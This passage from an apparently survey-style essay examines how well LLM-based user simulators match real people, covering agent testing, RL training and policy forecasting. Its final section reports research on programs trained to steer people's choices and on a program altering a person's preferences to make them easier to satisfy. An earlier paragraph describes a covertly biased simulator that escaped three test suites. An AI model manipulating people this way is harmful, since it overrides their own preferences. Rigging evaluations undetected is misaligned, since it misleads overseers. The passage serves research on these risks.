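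The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than people did. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and seldom blamed the agent when something went wrong. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. The people were also playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. Chance probably exaggerates the first gap, because the agent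 failed some of those tasks all five times through bad luck.

That explanation does not account for the differences between groups, because the groups worked on the same tasks. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. A developer who tested it only on simulated customers would not discover this difference.

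Training an assistant with a simulated user can fail to make it better for real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Training with a language model instructed to act as a user raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. But when people compared the trained assistant with the original on writing tasks, they preferred the trained one only 50.6 per cent of the time.

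Another copy of the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study of 283 people, participants preferred this assistant to the original 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3 per cent of the time. In a separate automated test, a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing one made no significant difference.

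Fine-tuning on real messages does not suit every purpose. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator with similar training, and it scored only 62 on their 100-point index of resemblance to people. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Zhou and colleagues think such specialised models struggle to follow the complicated instructions in customer-service tasks, which matter less in open conversation.

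Changing the prompt can improve one aspect of a simulator and damage another. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also warns that adding a persona can make behaviour look more realistic but the results of conversations less realistic. Existing checks can miss such faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulator altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of three test suites for simulators detected it.

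### Matching behaviour without matching reactions

A simulated user may behave like a person on average but respond differently to what the other side does. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with people in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers were still weighing the decision, compared with 75 per cent of simulated ones. Testing a sales agent on the simulated customers would therefore overstate how many people are still undecided after a pitch.

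Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured such reactions with newer models. Simulators wrote the user's next message in real conversations where a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. When real users replied, they pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1 per cent of each.

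This simulator's responses depended more on whether the chatbot was right. When the opinion it was supposed to hold was false, it often disputed the chatbot's endorsement of that opinion. Simulators built on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the human difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements, although they pushed back much more often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because language models labelled all the messages and the chatbot had not challenged users at random.

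### Forecasting a market or a policy

Huang draws on a distinction between matching the current level of a behaviour and matching the effect of a policy on it, which is crucial for policy forecasts. A simulation that is always ten points too high can still correctly predict the effect of a new rule, while one that reproduces current behaviour perfectly can get that effect completely wrong.

The pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe shows how this can happen when simulated people are too rational. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would raise the fraction of a unit that the higher-priced seller sells from 0.2 to 0.8. Simulated sellers who play the Nash equilibrium charge the same price in both cases, so the regulator would expect the rule to leave prices unchanged. In the experiment, people charged only slightly more than the equilibrium price at 0.2, so the simulation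 would have looked quite accurate there, but they charged about twice that price at 0.8.

Simulated people who are too cooperative make enforcement look unnecessary. At the average rate of decline that Burton-Chellew and West found in public goods games, people who begin by giving about half their money would give about 27 per cent by round ten. Contributions from Teo's language models rose instead, and from the same starting point would reach 55 to 60 per cent. A planner might then conclude that a voluntary fund could sustain itself.

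If simulated people are too alike, small changes can seem to have enormous effects. Suppose the minimum subsidy that households need to insulate their homes is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Raising the subsidy from $400 to $600 would persuade another 20 per cent of households. In a simulation where every household needs the average of $500, the same increase persuades all of them, and a further rise to $800 persuades no more. Saxena and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when language models chose jobs, as their choices tended to switch abruptly as wages changed.

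A simulation can also predict behaviour correctly but get its cause wrong. In the report-writing problem, the naive student and an impatient exponential agent both finish on day 4. A binding deadline of day 2 would raise the naive student's total from 7 to 12, counting every day equally, but would make the exponential agent worse off by its own discounting. A school that modelled naive students as exponential agents would conclude that the deadline harmed them.

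These calculations are based on laboratory games and invented examples. They don't compare forecasts with the results of real policies. Doing so would require data from before and after a policy change, including data the simulation's designers had not seen.

### When the model is accurate enough to exploit

A good model of human weaknesses can also help someone exploit them. The naive customer in Skalse and Abate's example would pay almost 2 for a gym membership they will never use, because they value the rest of the plan at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. A gym that knew this could nearly double its price. A bookmaker with a good model of loss aversion could offer the double-or-nothing bet only to people who had just lost $5. If the chance of losing again were 60 per cent, each person who accepted would lose another $1 on average.

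Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed in 2020 that a program can learn to do this without being told what the weaknesses are. They trained a neural network to simulate a person by predicting people's choices from records of earlier ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, which influenced what the simulated person experienced and was rewarded for steering their choices towards a target. The second program then influenced real people in three kinds of task, including one in which they exchanged money with a partner.

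More faithful simulators could make this kind of training more effective. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* suggests improving simulated customers with records of real people who decided not to buy. This would make tests of sales agents more realistic, but a company could also use the simulator to train an agent to overcome those people's objections.

A program can exploit people even if its designer means well. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that is meant to satisfy a person's preferences but can also change the person's behaviour. If the program assigns even a small probability to the changed behaviour reflecting what the person really wants, it may gain by giving them preferences that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann propose counting an action as an override of someone's preferences if it leads them to behave in ways that serve those preferences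 badly. Applying this test requires knowing the person's original preferences, which their behaviour alone cannot reveal.
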